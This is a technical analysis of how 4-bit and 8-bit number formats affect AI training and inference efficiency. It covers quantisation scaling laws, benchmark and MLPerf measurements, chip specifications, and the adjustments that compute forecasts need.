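Castro and colleagues, mostly at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, use a scaling law in which rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens. Their MXFP4 training method, Quartet, has a parameter efficiency of 0.64 and a data efficiency of 0.94, measured against a baseline that they treat as lossless. A 10-billion-parameter model trained with Quartet on 1 trillion tokens therefore performs like a 6.4-billion-parameter baseline model trained on 940 billion tokens.

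With a parameter efficiency of 0.64 and a token efficiency of 0.94, matching the baseline takes 1/0.64 = 1.56 times the parameters and 1/0.94 = 1.06 times the tokens, or 1.56 × 1.06 = 1.66 times the compute. If 4-bit training were twice as fast as FP8, the net gain would be a factor of 1.2. With the speedup of about 1.8 measured on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, it would be 1.08. The strongest earlier method tested, which used 4-bit integers, had efficiencies of 0.50 and 0.15 and would need 13 times the compute.

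The experiments support NVIDIA's choice to use stochastic rounding only for gradients. In the forward pass, rounding to the nearest value gave a parameter efficiency of 0.61, compared with 0.44 for stochastic rounding. In the backward pass, nearest rounding worked better in short runs, but stochastic rounding worked better in runs longer than about 400 tokens per parameter.

### An error that more compute doesn't remove

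Under Quartet's law, a developer can always compensate for low precision with more parameters and data. Kim and colleagues, from Seoul National University and Amazon, argue that some of the lost accuracy is permanent. In their example, a weight should ideally be 0.25 but can only be 0 or 1. However long training lasts, the rounded weight keeps switching between the two and spends a quarter of its time at 1.

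They therefore add two constants to the law, one for each pass, that don't depend on model size or data. They fitted both laws to small models and predicted the loss of larger ones from the Quartet experiment. The new law's squared error was 11 times smaller than the old law's. In their own 375 runs, it was 1.6 to 4.4 times smaller.

In those runs, NVFP4 kept 92% of the effective parameters and all of the effective tokens, but added a permanent 0.015 to the loss in the forward pass and 0.008 in the backward pass. MXFP8 added only 0.0025 in total. The table applies the fitted constants to three training budgets, with BF16 as the baseline.

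| Training operations in BF16 | Loss above the floor | Cost of MXFP8 | Cost of NVFP4 | Speedup NVFP4 needs over MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.53 | 1.04× | 1.3× | 1.25× |
| 10²² | 0.18 | 1.08× | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.06 | 1.2× | 8.6× | 7.1× |

The best precision therefore rises with the compute budget, whereas it would fall if larger models tolerated rounding better. In an example from Kim and colleagues, MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16, and NVFP4 is three times as fast. The forward pass should then switch from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at a budget of around 10²⁰ operations, and the backward pass at around 5 × 10²².

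The last row of the table is much less certain than the first. The largest run behind the law used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the row extrapolates by a factor of 6,000. The loss gap it implies is only 0.9%, similar to the gaps in long 4-bit runs. Closing that gap takes an enormous amount of extra compute because the loss is already so close to the fitted floor, and data from models with less than a billion parameters can't determine the floor that precisely.

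### A direct measurement of 36%

The extra compute can also be measured without a scaling law, by training the less accurate version until it catches up. NVIDIA did this in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* with the 8-billion-parameter model, whose loss gap after 1 trillion tokens was about one percentage point larger in MXFP4 than in NVFP4. The MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 version. Because the model size was the same, it also needed 36% more compute, and MXFP4 has no speed advantage over NVFP4 on NVIDIA's chips to offset the increase.

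Under the Chinchilla constants, closing a one-point gap takes 1.36 times the compute when the loss is about 2.1. The formula therefore matches the measurement if the model's loss was somewhat further above the irreducible loss than in the worked example.

The 36% figure is specific to NVIDIA's training recipes. In Hu's 8-billion-parameter runs, the recipe mattered more than the format. Two alternative versions of NVFP4 ended 2.2% and 2.7% above BF16, slightly worse than the best MXFP4 version, while MXFP4 without a Hadamard transform ended 6.5% above BF16.

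### Reasons the conversion may overstate the cost

Benchmark scores often barely change when the loss does. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 64 billion tokens, whose loss was 0.84% higher in FP4 than in BF16. Its average accuracy was 49.76% in FP4 and 49.86% in BF16. By the Chinchilla constants, closing the loss gap would take about 1.23 times the compute, which seems like a lot for a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy.

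Nearly equal benchmark scores don't show that the conversion is too pessimistic, because a BF16 model trained with a fifth less compute might also have scored almost the same. The benchmarks can't detect the difference between the 4-bit and BF16 models, and they wouldn't detect an equally small difference from any other cause. A better test would compare the 4-bit model with BF16 models trained on progressively less compute. The conversion is too pessimistic if the 4-bit model matches one with a larger budget than the formula predicts.

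Finishing in higher precision is better evidence. NVIDIA switched the forward pass of its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 late in training, which reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. At a loss of 1.9, the compute needed to offset the gap falls from 2.3 times the original to 1.33 times. The 6% of the computation that moves to BF16 takes four times as long as in FP4 at the B200's peak rates, so the run takes about 18% longer. Including that time, the total is 1.33 × 1.18 = 1.57 times, still far below 2.3. Even switching both passes for less than the last 1% of training closed much of the gap.

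So the master weights had already learned most of what the model seemed to be missing, but 4-bit rounding hid it. The model doesn't need more data to close that part of the gap. This also fits Kim and colleagues' explanation, because weights stop jumping between rounded values when the rounding stops. However, the repaired model runs in BF16, and rounding it to 4 bits again for users could bring back some of the damage.

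The gap may also shrink with scale. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 10 to 324 million parameters and found that the fitted gap between FP4 and BF16 decreased as compute grew, though it didn't disappear. Their three much larger runs don't show a clear trend.

### Reasons it may understate the cost

The noise in benchmark scores can also hide real damage. When Agrusa and colleagues compared Mosaic with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, Mosaic had the lower loss but scored 27.6 on MMLU-Pro against 29.7 for NVIDIA's recipe, a difference within the noise. A developer who relied on benchmark scores could easily accept a loss gap that would take a large amount of compute to close.

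A short run may also underestimate the gap in a long one. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* reports that low-precision training has a data limit, beyond which more data makes the model worse. The limit is higher for larger models, more bits and smaller blocks. Past that limit, extra tokens can't close the gap, so no amount of extra compute makes up for the lost accuracy unless the model also grows.

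Heavily trained models are also harder to quantize afterwards. When Kumar and colleagues trained models in BF16 and then rounded the weights, the added loss rose roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter and grew exponentially as they removed bits. For small models trained on many tokens, further training eventually increased the loss after rounding. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that larger or undertrained models tolerated low-bit rounding better than fully trained ones, according to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024).

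This matters because developers train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in low precision lose less accuracy when rounded later, which reduces the problem.

### When a cheaper format is worth using

A cheaper format is worth using if its end-to-end speedup is larger than its compute-equivalent cost. Turning the formula around gives the largest loss gap that a speedup S can pay for:

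largest gap = (S^s − 1) × (L − E)/L

The table uses a loss of 1.9, the published exponent and two possible floors.

| End-to-end speedup | Largest gap with a floor of 1.69 | Largest gap with a floor of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| 1.59× | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2× | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The long 4-bit runs with full BF16 baselines ended with gaps of about 0.8% to 1.5%. With gaps this large, training entirely in 4-bit is a close call even with a speedup of 2, and the developer should look for a mixture of formats that gives more speedup relative to the accuracy lost.

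The backward pass is the best place to start using 4 bits because it accounts for two thirds of the computation and, in Kim and colleagues' fit, NVFP4 does about half as much permanent damage there as in the forward pass. Which layers stay in higher precision also matters more in the backward pass. With half the blocks in MXFP8 for that pass, choosing the first and last blocks left 33% of the gap between all-NVFP4 and all-MXFP8, while choosing the middle blocks left 71%. In the forward pass, both choices left about half.

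If the developer closes the accuracy gap by making the model larger, the extra parameters add compute to every token. At Quartet's parameter efficiency of 0.64, the model has to be 1.56 times as large. It would still run 1.28 times as fast in FP4 as the original does in FP8, provided that FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 at the same model size, which it often isn't when memory is the bottleneck.

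## Estimating the gain that remains over current accelerators

The best evidence on the remaining gain comes from jobs that ran in several formats on the same chip. NVIDIA trained language models with 8 billion parameters on B200 chips and measured each chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Measured gain over BF16 | Peak gain over BF16 | Implied arithmetic share |
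|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | – | – | – |
| FP8, one scale factor per matrix | 1,547 | 1.33× | 2× | 49% |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32× | 2× | 49% |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59× | 4× | 49% |

The last column comes from solving the gain formula for the arithmetic share of run time:

arithmetic share = (1 − 1/measured gain) / (1 − 1/peak gain)

For NVFP4 this gives (1 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.49, so about half of the BF16 training time went to arithmetic that NVFP4 speeds up. If that arithmetic took no time, training would be about twice as fast as in BF16, but only 1.24 times as fast as in NVFP4.

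### How firm that ceiling is

The three shares agree so closely partly by luck. Keeping the last four blocks of layers in BF16 slowed the NVFP4 run, but the run also had enough spare memory to process four sequences at a time instead of two, which sped it up. Correcting for the BF16 blocks alone would raise its arithmetic share from 49% to 56%.

Some of the other half is also arithmetic, because attention and the output layer stayed in 16 bits. By Hu's count for a model of this size, attention accounts for 22% of the operations at a context of 8,192 tokens, and the output layer for 5%. NVIDIA's BF16 run reached 52% of the chip's peak rate, so these operations took at least 14% of the run time. This gives a rough time budget, with the BF16 run set to 100 units.

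| Part of the run | BF16 | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 49 | 24.5 | 12 |
| Attention and output layer | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Everything else | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 75.5 | 63 |

"Everything else" includes moving data, converting numbers between formats, communication between chips and updating the weights. If all arithmetic, including attention, took no time or energy, the NVFP4 run would shrink from 63 units to 37, and the maximum gain over NVFP4 would be 1.7x instead of 1.24x.

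Better software can also shrink the last row. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GB200 systems, which contain a slightly faster version of the B200. NVIDIA's software for NVFP4 processed 27,600 tokens per second per chip, 1.47 times the BF16 rate. Hu's own software merges the scaling and packing of 4-bit numbers with neighbouring steps, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. It reached 37,200 tokens per second in MXFP4.

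That is 1.35 times the speed of NVIDIA's 4-bit software, more than the 1.24 times estimated if arithmetic took no time. Both versions multiplied 4-bit numbers, so the gain came from the work around the multiplications. A larger batch also helped.

The comparison has to account for loss as well as speed, because the versions ended with different losses. The table uses the published Chinchilla constants to convert each loss gap into extra compute.

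| Version | Speedup over BF16 | Loss gap | Extra compute needed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44× | 0.87% | 1.22× | 1.18× |
| NVFP4 in all blocks | 1.47× | 1.34% | 1.35× | 1.09× |
| Hu's MXFP4 with a Hadamard transform | 1.98× | 2.11% | 1.59× | 1.24× |
| Hu's MXFP4 without the transform | 2.01× | 6.53% | 3.8× | 0.53× |

The fastest version has by far the worst net gain. The other three differ greatly in speed but only slightly in net gain. The conversion may understate the net gain in the third row, because that model's loss was 0.3% lower than the BF16 model's on a separate set of validation texts.

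### The step from 8 bits to 4

Large developers already train in FP8, so the gain from FP8 to FP4 matters more than the gain from BF16 to FP4. In NVIDIA's test it was 1.20 (1,850/1,540). Cim and colleagues got the same figure on AMD's MI355X, where training steps were 20% faster in MXFP4 than in FP8. If 4-bit arithmetic doubles that chip's peak rate, the linear layers took a third of the FP8 run time. The B200 time budget also gives about a third (24.5 of 75.5 units).

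The speedup over FP8 was 9–10% after accounting for the 8–9% more tokens that MXFP4 needed. This is the most direct published figure for the gain from moving from FP8 to FP4, because it measures the time to reach a fixed quality without relying on a scaling law. But it comes from a fairly small model and a short run.

### What the MLPerf results add

MLPerf Training is an industry competition in which companies train the same models to a required accuracy as fast as they can. If a number format harms learning, the measured training time already includes the extra compute needed to reach that accuracy, at least for short runs.

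In the 2025 round, version 5.1, NVIDIA used NVFP4 for every language model, with the last few training steps in FP8. NVIDIA reported that performance per chip on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose 42% over the previous round's FP8 entry. Better software also contributed to this gain. If the format alone had produced it, the linear layers would have taken 59% of the FP8 run time, a far larger share than in the 8-billion-parameter models. A larger share is plausible, since linear layers grow faster than attention as a model gets wider.

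The software's contribution could have been large. NVIDIA reports for round 6.0 that software alone raised DeepSeek-V3's speed on the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip between the spring and summer of 2026, a factor of 1.27. If software contributed equally in the earlier round, the switch to NVFP4 would account for a factor of only 1.12, which would imply a share of 21%. However, DeepSeek-V3 was new to the competition, and its software probably had more room for improvement than Llama's.

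Some software gains were larger than any gain from changing the number format. Merging steps and removing the CPU from the training loop sped up GPT-OSS-20B by 93%. On DeepSeek-V3, overlapping communication between chips with computation gave an 8% speedup, and balancing the work between groups of chips gave 4%.

Attention is also moving to fewer bits. In round 5.1, switching its inputs from BF16 to FP8 made attention up to 1.3 times as fast and sped up the whole training run of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 5%. In round 6.0, NVIDIA used MXFP8 for attention in DeepSeek-V3 as well.

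Comparisons between chips show how much else changes along with the arithmetic. NVIDIA gives these speeds for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 512 chips.

| System | Round | Format | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5.0 | FP8 | 1.0× |
| GB200 | 5.0 | FP8 | 2.2× |
| GB200 | 5.1 | NVFP4 | 3.2× |
| GB300 | 5.1 | NVFP4 | 4.2× |

The GB300's peak FP4 rate is 1.5 times the GB200's. In the time budget, that alone would cut the linear layers from 12 units to 8 and make the run only 1.07 times as fast. The measured speedup is 1.3 times. The GB300 also has 1.5 times as much memory and computes softmax, a step in attention, twice as fast. In its account of round 6.0, NVIDIA attributes the GB300's advantage mainly to its larger memory and power budget.

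Faster hardware also costs more. The GB200 in NVFP4 is 3.2 times as fast as the H100 but delivers only 1.9 times as much training per dollar at public rental prices. Changing the number format on a chip the developer already rents brings no such price increase.

The effect of the number format is harder to isolate in AMD's results. AMD switched from FP8 to MXFP4 for both of its language-model entries in round 6.0. The performance of its MI350X and MI355X chips rose by a double-digit percentage in seven months, which MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) attributes to hardware, software and MXFP4 together. AMD also reports a 3.5-fold gain on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in just over a year, but both the chip and the format changed in that comparison, from an MI300X in MXFP8 to an MI355X in MXFP4.

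### Peak rates of the newest chips

The next generation already devotes much of its arithmetic to short formats. The table gives dense peak rates in PFLOPS and memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. The figures for Rubin come from NVIDIA, those for the MI455X from AMD, and most of those for Google's two chips from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Huawei published the rates for its chip, and the chip's bandwidth comes from *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* (Tom's Hardware).

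| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | FP4 operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 | 1,820 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 23.3 | 1,730 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | – | about 6.3 | 12.6 | 6.5 | 1,930 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | – | about 10.1 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 1,170 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1,250 |

Google states that FP4 doubles the speed of the TPU 8t's matrix unit, so the chip's FP8 rate is half its FP4 rate. For the TPU 8i, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 million trillion FP8 operations per second for 1,152 chips. This equals the FP4 rate per chip, so 4-bit numbers apparently save memory on the TPU 8i but don't speed up its arithmetic.

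None of these specifications lists a higher rate for formats shorter than 4 bits. Rubin and the MI455X run 6-bit formats at the same rate as FP8. According to the system totals in Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, Huawei's next chip also runs FP4 at twice the FP8 rate.

Chip makers are devoting more of their circuits to low-precision formats such as FP4 and FP8. AMD's MI455X, for example, has four times the peak rate of the MI355X in those two formats but only twice the rate in most others, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

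The more low-bit units a chip has, the less it gains from improving them further. Compared with the B200, Rubin has 3.9 times the FP4 rate, 1.8 times the BF16 rate and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. If each row of the NVFP4 time budget speeds up by the matching factor, with "everything else" following memory bandwidth, the linear layers fall from 12 units to 3, attention and the output layer from 14 to 8, and everything else from 37 to 15. Even if FP4 arithmetic then took no time, this run would be only about 1.13 times faster. Moving attention to FP8 could make it up to 1.3 times faster, because Rubin's FP8 rate is more than four times its BF16 rate.

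Google's TPU 8t can round numbers and compute softmax while its matrix unit is multiplying, so these remaining steps delay the multiplications less often. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, Google's engineers said at the conference that not every function can use FP4, and that they doubled performance per watt by handling mixed precision efficiently.

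### An estimate for training

The training estimate uses the B200 time budget and changes one row at a time. The FP8 baseline takes 75.5 units and the FP4 baseline takes 63, both with attention in BF16.

| Case | Linear layers | Attention and output layer | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, starting from FP8 | 24.5 | 11 | 37 | 72.5 |
| Low, starting from FP4 | 12 | 11 | 37 | 60 |
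| Central | 12 | 11 | 29 | 52 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 21 | 35 |

In the low case, the only improvement is FP8 attention. NVIDIA measured a 5% speedup, which reduces the FP4 baseline by 3 units, and the same 3 units are subtracted from the FP8 baseline in the table. A developer who starts from FP8 keeps the linear layers in FP8, because the accuracy lost to 4-bit training would outweigh the savings. The gain is 1.04× over the FP8 baseline and 1.05× over the FP4 baseline.

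The central case puts the linear layers in FP4 and takes 8 units off "everything else". Hu's fastest stable version would justify taking off 16 units if its whole 1.35-fold advantage carried over. But its speed works out to about 2,160 TFLOP/s, only 1.17 times NVIDIA's 1,850, and part of that difference may come from the GB200 being the faster chip. Half the saving, or 8 units, is therefore a safer assumption.

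The run is then 75.5/52 = 1.45 times as fast as in FP8, before adjusting for lost accuracy. The adjustment divides the speedup by about 1.09 in the AMD test and by about 1.33 for the 0.5% loss gap that NVIDIA reached by finishing in higher precision. Using a middle value of 1.2 leaves a net gain of 1.2. Compared with FP4, the gain is 63/52, also 1.2, and needs no adjustment because the FP4 baseline already includes the lost accuracy.

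The high case assumes that attention and the output layer run twice as fast, that all of Hu's software saving carries over, and that new circuits fit 1.7 times as much 4-bit arithmetic into the same area. Zou and colleagues reached that density in simulation with approximate multipliers, and logarithmic circuits might match it. With an accuracy penalty of 1.09, the gain is 2.0 times relative to FP8 and 1.8 times relative to FP4.

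Much of this gain comes from software. If "everything else" stayed at 37 units, the central estimate would fall to a gain of 1.05 over either baseline, and the high estimate to about 1.4 over FP8 and 1.2 over FP4. Counting the software savings is still reasonable, because much of the work they remove exists only to prepare numbers for low-precision arithmetic.

Even the high case excludes training below 4 bits. Halving the linear layers' 12 units would speed up the FP4 run by a factor of 1.1, so the benefit would disappear if training needed 10% more compute. Published training methods lose far more than that at 2 bits.

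### An estimate for inference

Inference needs a different estimate because decode depends mostly on how many bytes the chip reads. In the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model serving 32 users, each with 8,000 tokens of context, the chip reads 2.05 gigabytes per token when the weights and KV cache are both in 8 bits.

| Weights | KV cache | Gigabytes per token | Gain over FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
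| 8 bits | 8 bits | 2.05 | – |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 1.55 | 1.3× |
| 4 bits | Half in 4 bits, half in 8 | 1.29 | 1.6× |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 1.03 | 2.0× |

Suppose an FP8 service spends 30% of its time on prefill and 70% on decode. The actual split varies greatly between services. If 4-bit arithmetic speeds up prefill by 1.2 times, as it did for training, an FP4 baseline with an 8-bit cache takes 25% (prefill) + 53% (decode) = 78% of the FP8 time.

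The central case also stores half the cache in 4 bits, which lowers the total to 69%, a gain of 1.45 over FP8. Four-bit models tend to give slightly longer answers, and if answers are 5% longer, the gain falls to about 1.4. The gain over the FP4 baseline is 78/69, or about 1.1.

In the high case, the whole cache is in 4 bits, prefill reaches the full twofold speedup, and answers do not get longer. The total is then 15 + 35 = 50% of the FP8 total, a gain of 2.0 over FP8 and 1.6 over FP4. The low case assumes that moving to 4 bits gives only the gain of about 1.12 that Chung and colleagues found in energy measurements when moving from BF16 to FP8 with large batches. Longer answers reduce that gain to 1.07.

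Compressing weights to 2 bits doesn't raise these figures, because even the best 2-bit models only roughly match 4-bit models that read the same number of bytes. If models trained with ternary weights from the start matched 4-bit models with the same number of parameters, the high case over FP8 would rise to about 2.5, but nobody has shown such a match for large models.

A comparison of two AMD chips shows how easily memory gains can be mistaken for arithmetic gains. The MI355X in MXFP4 ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 2.7 times the speed of the older MI325X in FP8, which AMD attributes to a better architecture and MXFP4. Memory bandwidth rose from 6 to 8 terabytes per second, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*. Reading half as many bytes from memory that is a third faster would by itself give a 2.67-fold speedup. Peak arithmetic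 throughput also rose nearly fourfold, so the test can't show whether memory or arithmetic determined the speed.

The four estimates together are:

| Task and baseline | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from FP8 | 1.04× | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| Training, from FP4 | 1.05× | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| Inference, from FP8 | 1.07× | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| Inference, from FP4 | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.6× |

These are gains in speed on a given chip, so they also apply to performance per dollar if the chip costs the same and to performance per joule if it draws the same power. An approximate multiplier that saves energy but no area would leave all the speeds unchanged and improve energy efficiency by a factor of less than 1.2.

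### Why the gains don't multiply

Advocates of different techniques often quote large savings. Multiplying these savings together overstates the total gain when the techniques save the same time or energy.

Suppose approximate multipliers and logarithmic circuits would each cut the linear layers in the FP4 run from 12 units to 7, making the run 63/58 = 1.09 times as fast. Both replace the same multiplier, so a chip can use only one of them, and the gain stays at 1.09 rather than the 1.18 that multiplying the two gains would give. Techniques that can be combined also reduce each other's savings. If a 2-bit format had already cut the linear layers to 6 units, either circuit would save only 2.5 units instead of 5.

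Savings in different parts of the run reinforce each other. Taking 7 units off attention gives a gain of 1.13, and taking 16 off "everything else" gives 1.34. Together they reduce the run from 63 units to 40, a gain of 1.58, which is slightly more than the product of the two separate gains. The safe method is to subtract each saving from the time or energy it affects, then calculate the ratio once.

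### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central estimate for training from FP8, which is 1.2.

| Input | Range | Resulting gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time for everything else | 37 to 21 units | 1.05× to 1.4× |
| Extra compute for 4-bit training | 1.33× to 1.09× | 1.1× to 1.3× |
| Linear layers' share of the FP8 run time | 21% to 59% | 1.15× to 1.35× |

The extra compute could also be well outside its range. If a very large model needed more than 1.45 times the compute, the developer would do better to stay in FP8. Developers could narrow this range by training a large model to the same loss in both formats and publishing how long each run took.

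For inference, context length matters most. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the data read during decode 1.8-fold with 1,000 tokens per user and 1.3-fold with 8,000.

### How far chips are from physical limits

Estimated physical limits allow much larger gains. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that conventional chips could perform at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They calculate that this is 207 times as efficient as the H100, assuming a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

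Real chips gain less from short formats than that assumption implies, so a direct comparison in FP4 gives a larger factor. NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10²¹ dense FP4 operations per second for a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips, or 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The limit is about 340 times higher. The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 70 to 1,700 times. The data centre's power also covers cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which the limit leaves out.

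Approximate arithmetic can supply only a small part of such a gain. Ho and colleagues calculate the energy of one operation as

energy = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

Changing the arithmetic reduces the number of transistors that switch and wires that charge. The estimate starts from an already simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation, so there isn't much left to remove. The estimate allows for up to 3,000 switches because real chips also need control circuits.

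The other terms depend on how the chip is made. Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts, the two ends of the range considered, would cut the energy used by the wires 36-fold. Shortening the average wire from 190 to 12.5 nanometres would cut it 15-fold. Either change would help exact arithmetic as much as approximate arithmetic.

The limit also leaves out external memory, because Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, reading one bit from today's DRAM would use as much energy as more than 20,000 operations. A chip near the limit would use almost all its energy on memory unless the energy efficiency of memory improved as much as that of arithmetic.

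At the cited prices, even a large energy saving would reduce the cost of computing only slightly. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so halving its energy use would have lowered the combined cost by less than 5%.

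## Adjusting compute forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from how much compute developers will have. More efficient arithmetic gives that amount a one-time increase, so each later point in the forecast arrives earlier. The shift is small if compute is growing fast anyway, and zero if the forecast already includes the gain.

### How forecasters build a compute estimate

A forecast of training compute usually multiplies three quantities:

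training compute = spending × peak operations per dollar × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that a job reaches. Some forecasters also multiply by algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. They call the product effective compute.

Spending drives most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that, as of November 2026, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The match is partly coincidence, because the chip trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. Algorithmic progress is less certain. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates that it is equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying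 it by 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

A shorter number format raises the peak rate but lowers utilization, because the rest of the job doesn't speed up. NVIDIA's training runs with 8-billion-parameter models on the B200 show the size of the effect.

| Format | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Measured rate (TFLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,250 | 1,165 | 52% |
| MXFP8 | 4,500 | 1,540 | 34% |
| NVFP4 | 9,000 | 1,850 | 21% |

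A forecaster who multiplied the FP4 peak rate by the BF16 utilization would expect about 4,700 TFLOP/s per chip, 2.5 times the measured speed. Any accuracy lost in 4-bit training also reduces the effective compute.

### Where ten years of chip gains came from

NVIDIA estimates a 1,000-fold gain per chip from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Dally splits this gain into four factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 1,000. Number formats contributed a factor of 16, so their share is ln 16 / ln 1,000 = 40%.

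| Source of the gain | Factor over ten years | Share on a logarithmic scale | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 1.32× |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 37% | 1.29× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 1.10× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 1.07× |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% | 2.0× |

Without the new formats, chips would have improved 62.5-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year instead of twofold. The total is somewhat high because the comparison uses the H100's sparse rate. A developer who carries out every multiplication gets a 500-fold gain.

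According to Epoch AI, chip performance at a fixed 16-bit precision, without Tensor Cores, has grown by 36% a year. At that rate, it doubles every 2.3 years and grows 22-fold in ten. Removing number formats, complex instructions and sparsity from Dally's total leaves a factor of only 2.5, probably because chips also became larger and drew more power, which Dally doesn't list separately.

Epoch AI also compares formats with plain FP32 and finds average gains of about 6-fold for TF32 (a 19-bit format), 11-fold for 16-bit formats on Tensor Cores and 13-fold for INT8. It attributes to these formats about half of the overall improvement since they appeared. That is a larger share than Dally's 40%, but it includes gains from the circuits that chip makers built for the formats. TF32 shows how much those circuits matter, because it gives a 6-fold gain while removing only 13 of 32 bits.

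### Counting the same gain twice

The easiest mistake is to add a gain from shorter formats to a hardware trend that already includes it. A forecaster might extend NVIDIA's twofold annual growth for four years, for a factor of 16, and then double that to 32 because FP4 is twice as fast as FP8. But past format changes contributed 1.32-fold a year to the trend, so the factor of 16 already includes a threefold gain from new formats, and doubling it counts FP4 twice.

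Whether a trend includes gains from number formats depends on which performance measure it uses. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the 32-bit rate, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses each chip's dense 8-bit rate to convert it into H100 equivalents.

| Trend | Measure | Would a move from FP8 to FP4 raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar (Our World in Data) | Peak 32-bit rate | No |
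| Chip performance, 36% a year (Epoch AI) | Peak 16-bit rate | No |
| Chip sales in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | Peak dense 8-bit rate | No |
| Chip performance per dollar, 49% a year (Epoch AI) | Peak rate × bits per number | Only if FP4 is more than twice as fast as FP8 |
| Training compute, fivefold a year (Epoch AI) | Operations performed, in any format | Yes |
| Gain per chip, twofold a year (Dally) | Peak rate in the fastest format | Yes |

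For the first three trends, a forecaster should add the format gain once, using the gain measured over a whole training run rather than the doubled peak rate.

The trend in performance per dollar overstates the gains for developers who still train in FP8. Multiplying by the number of bits makes an FP4 operation count half as much as an FP8 operation, which cancels the usual doubling of speed. But the GB300's FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers 1.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200. The two chips have the same FP8 rate, so the advantage almost certainly comes from FP4. The GB300 accounted for 53% of the chip spending in the data in the last quarter of 2025, and counting it at its FP8 rate would lower that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 18%.

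Epoch AI doesn't adjust its training-compute trend for precision. In AMD's test, training in MXFP4 was 20% faster than in FP8, so the same chips running for the same time would add 20% more operations to the count. Nearly half of those extra operations would only make up for accuracy lost to the lower precision.

Forecasters can also double count gains from higher utilization. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an argument by the company's Dan Fu that developers vastly underuse current chips and that designing software and hardware together will deliver the next tenfold gain in performance. Part of that unused capacity exists only because FP4 raised the chips' peak rate. The central estimate of a 1.2-fold training gain already assumes that better software recovers some of this part, so a forecaster who also assumes rising utilization should exclude that recovery from the utilization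 gain.

### Why this source of growth is running out

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. At the past rate of 1.32-fold a year, gains from number formats double about every two and a half years, so two more doublings would sustain the trend for five years at most. The remaining halvings will probably contribute much less, since even a format twice as fast as FP4 would speed up a 4-bit training run only 1.1-fold.

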